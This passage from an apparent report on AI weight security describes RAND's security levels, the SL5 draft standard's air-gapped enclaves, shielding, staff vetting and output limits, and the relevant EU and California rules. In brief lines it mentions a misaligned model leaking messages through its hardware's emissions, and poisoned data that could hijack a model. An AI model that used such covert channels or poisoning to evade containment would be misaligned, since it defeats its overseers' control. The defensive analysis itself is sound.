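The levels concern only the theft of secret weights, not their integrity or availability, so they set no target for a hospital with an open-weight model. But many lower-level measures would protect the hospital's prompts and passwords, and any weights it has trained further on private data.

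- SL1 requires regular updates, multifactor login, an access log, and permissions that give people only what their work needs. RAND advises organisations at this level to use existing security products, since home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them.
- SL2 requires the organisation to keep weights on servers and off laptops, track every copy, and hold the encryption keys in a key-management system. Guards control entry to the data centre, and outsiders test the defences. This level doesn't cover insiders.
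- SL3 adds protection against insiders and organised crime. Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Searchers check the building for hidden devices, and the security team plants decoys on the network.

The LiteLLM gateways that accepted a key from the documentation would fail SL1. A competent IT department can reach SL2, but SL3 is a large step up because it requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. From SL4, RAND does not trust software alone at critical points and requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, along with confidential computing where available.

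RAND generally advises completing one level before spending on the next. An organisation that needs a high level within a few years should make an exception for measures that take a long time to build.

### The network in the SL5 draft

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of SL5 that need years of preparation. The draft consists of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. People from several AI laboratories contributed, including security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the draft says that contributing doesn't mean endorsing all of it.

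The assumed attacker is OC5. The main intended user is a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The protected network has no connection to the outside, so it can't serve the public, but such a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale.

This air-gapped network can still cover several sites, including an office in a city far from the data centre. Traffic between sites goes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the data.

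The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility and can't connect directly to another enclave. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature may run there.

The draft limits how fast data can leave, as Anthropic does, but enforces the limit in hardware, so an intruder who controls all the software can't raise it. With no public customers, a laboratory could probably set the limit lower than Anthropic can, although thousands of AI agents doing research might also produce a lot of text. The draft gives no figure, and the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the laboratory needs. Anything too big for the link has to travel on an encrypted drive.

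### Rooms and staff

All the network's equipment and terminals are in "Red Zones", which follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with radio shielding, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Conditioned power lines prevent spies from using the computers' electricity use to work out what they are doing.

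The racks that process protected models need their own shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This guards against spies with antennas and against an AI model that might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but this version contains no measures specifically against misaligned models.

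The draft standard assigns human staff to five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Depending on their level, employees must report foreign contacts, give notice of travel or accept restrictions on later jobs. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be from the top level.

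### One experiment under these rules

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new training method and has the protected model write the code. Under the draft, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher leaves their phone outside, enters a Red Zone and sits down at a wired terminal.
2. If the experiment needs a public dataset, the dataset first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it for content designed to corrupt or hijack a model, and people review what the software flags.
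3. The researcher asks the protected model for a plan. The model runs inside the enclave, which can remove its working notes and send out only the answer, to save bandwidth.
4. The code runs on a smaller model outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges. It doesn't need a full human review.
5. If the method looks promising, the researcher prepares a version to train the protected model itself. This code has to pass testing and get a signature before it enters the enclave.
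6. If the run crashes, the researcher can't log in and try a quick fix, because the draft bans interactive coding in the enclave. They correct the code outside and submit it again.
7. The enclave combines the measurements into a short table of results before sending them out. If a second site needs the newly trained model, somebody has to carry it there on an encrypted drive.

Step 4 is intended to keep everyday research fast, but Step 1 may be the bigger obstacle. Only staff at the top sensitivity level may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, an ordinary researcher would need either the clearance meant for custodians of the weights or an escort for the whole working day. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to either relax the rule or clear far more people than just the custodians, which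 would weaken the screening.

### What nobody can supply yet

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several gaps, the first of which is in the chips. They want accelerators such as GPUs to block the host from accessing their memory, whatever the host's software does. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the CPU for this, and TEE.fail defeated that protection.

The accelerator would also have to block attacks that combine individually harmless operations. One approved operation might reveal only a few numbers, but a compromised host could run many of them in an order that reveals the weights. Firmware could check the whole sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the accelerator could allow only a few large operations that experts have checked in advance. This option doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the laboratory's own software harder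 to write.

The draft requires the laboratory to screen incoming data, but acknowledges that the best current tools are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Until better tools exist, a state could try to plant poisoned text on the public internet and wait for the laboratory to bring it in.

Vetting is weak too, because a private company can't look into a person's past the way a government can. Privacy law in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer monitors staff. The company's own security chief certifies the building, and the SL5 draft standard asks whether that provides meaningful assurance.

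The SL5 draft standard also leaves open whether two encryption devices are enough to protect a long-distance link against a state. Large training runs normally exchange updates between machines continually, so training one model across several sites may be impossible if their enclaves can exchange large amounts of data only on drives. The draft's one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is a form of training in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day.

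RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that SL5 sites can be built today with proven technology, such as links that physically carry data in one direction only. But these sites would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, and would suit national security work or emergency response better than research. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its conclusion rests on the individual technologies rather than on a tested site.

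### Whether to start now

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That requires early work, because a chip maker has to include security features before it finalises the design, and a laboratory can't easily add shielding to a finished building. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If that is right, a laboratory that waits until its models are worth spending a billion dollars to steal will start this work years too late.

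Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, made the case more bluntly in her talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025). She guessed that most leading laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and said the effort was about three years late. She argued that even an imperfect defence would make attacks much more expensive. She also expects states to turn to sabotage, which would remain a danger even if a rival had caught up and had no need to steal anything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level. He led the 2024 RAND report, so both he and Thiergart are promoting frameworks they helped create.

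The first objection is that this level of security would slow research. Thiergart herself says that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strict government-style separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. In the 2024 interviews, some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work.

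A few experts told RAND that no system, including one that met SL5, would seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against everyone. Critics with experience of high-security work predict that companies will reject the isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something weaker and describe it as equivalent. Self-certification would make that easy. US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches even though they work in the kind of rooms the draft imitates.

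These objections would be strong if the draft promised that a private company could stop a determined state by itself, but it says that government involvement may prove necessary. They are weaker as a case against starting on the slow parts now, because a hardware limit on outbound data and a small, closed enclave would also stop criminals and most insiders. However, the draft gives no cost estimate, so a laboratory can't yet judge whether keeping the option open is worth the money.

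Even a perfect enclave would leave research know-how exposed, because a bandwidth cap can't stop an employee from describing a training technique to an outsider. In its 2026 report on protecting such know-how, RAND expects the top security levels to restrict researchers' travel and conversations, which would intrude on daily work more than guarding a file does.

### What the law requires

Neither the RAND levels nor the SL5 draft is binding. The EU and California rules on protecting weights apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to organisations that only host an open-weight one. The hospital in Bonn still has to protect patient records under other laws, whichever model it runs.

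Providers of general-purpose AI must comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can show that they do by signing its voluntary code of practice or in another way. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter requires these providers to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access. Its terms include naming the attackers the defences should stop, checking the backgrounds of people with access to the weights, and arranging outside reviews. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download.

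The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives two years for models already on the market when the rules took effect, so in late 2026 enforcement should cover only newer models.

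California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, as PolicyRisk summarises. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) notes that the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply with defences well below SL5, as long as it described them accurately.

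Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law's definition includes stolen weights, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a state copied a model and kept it secret, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, even if it noticed.

NIST's publications are voluntary for private organisations, and its planned control overlays for AI are still at an early stage. A separate NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), was open for comments until 25 September. It analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks of AI data centres. It leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain, where the SL5 draft demands the most, to a later project. A company that only hosts an open-weight model may still find the NIST draft useful, since it also covers the management controllers inside servers.
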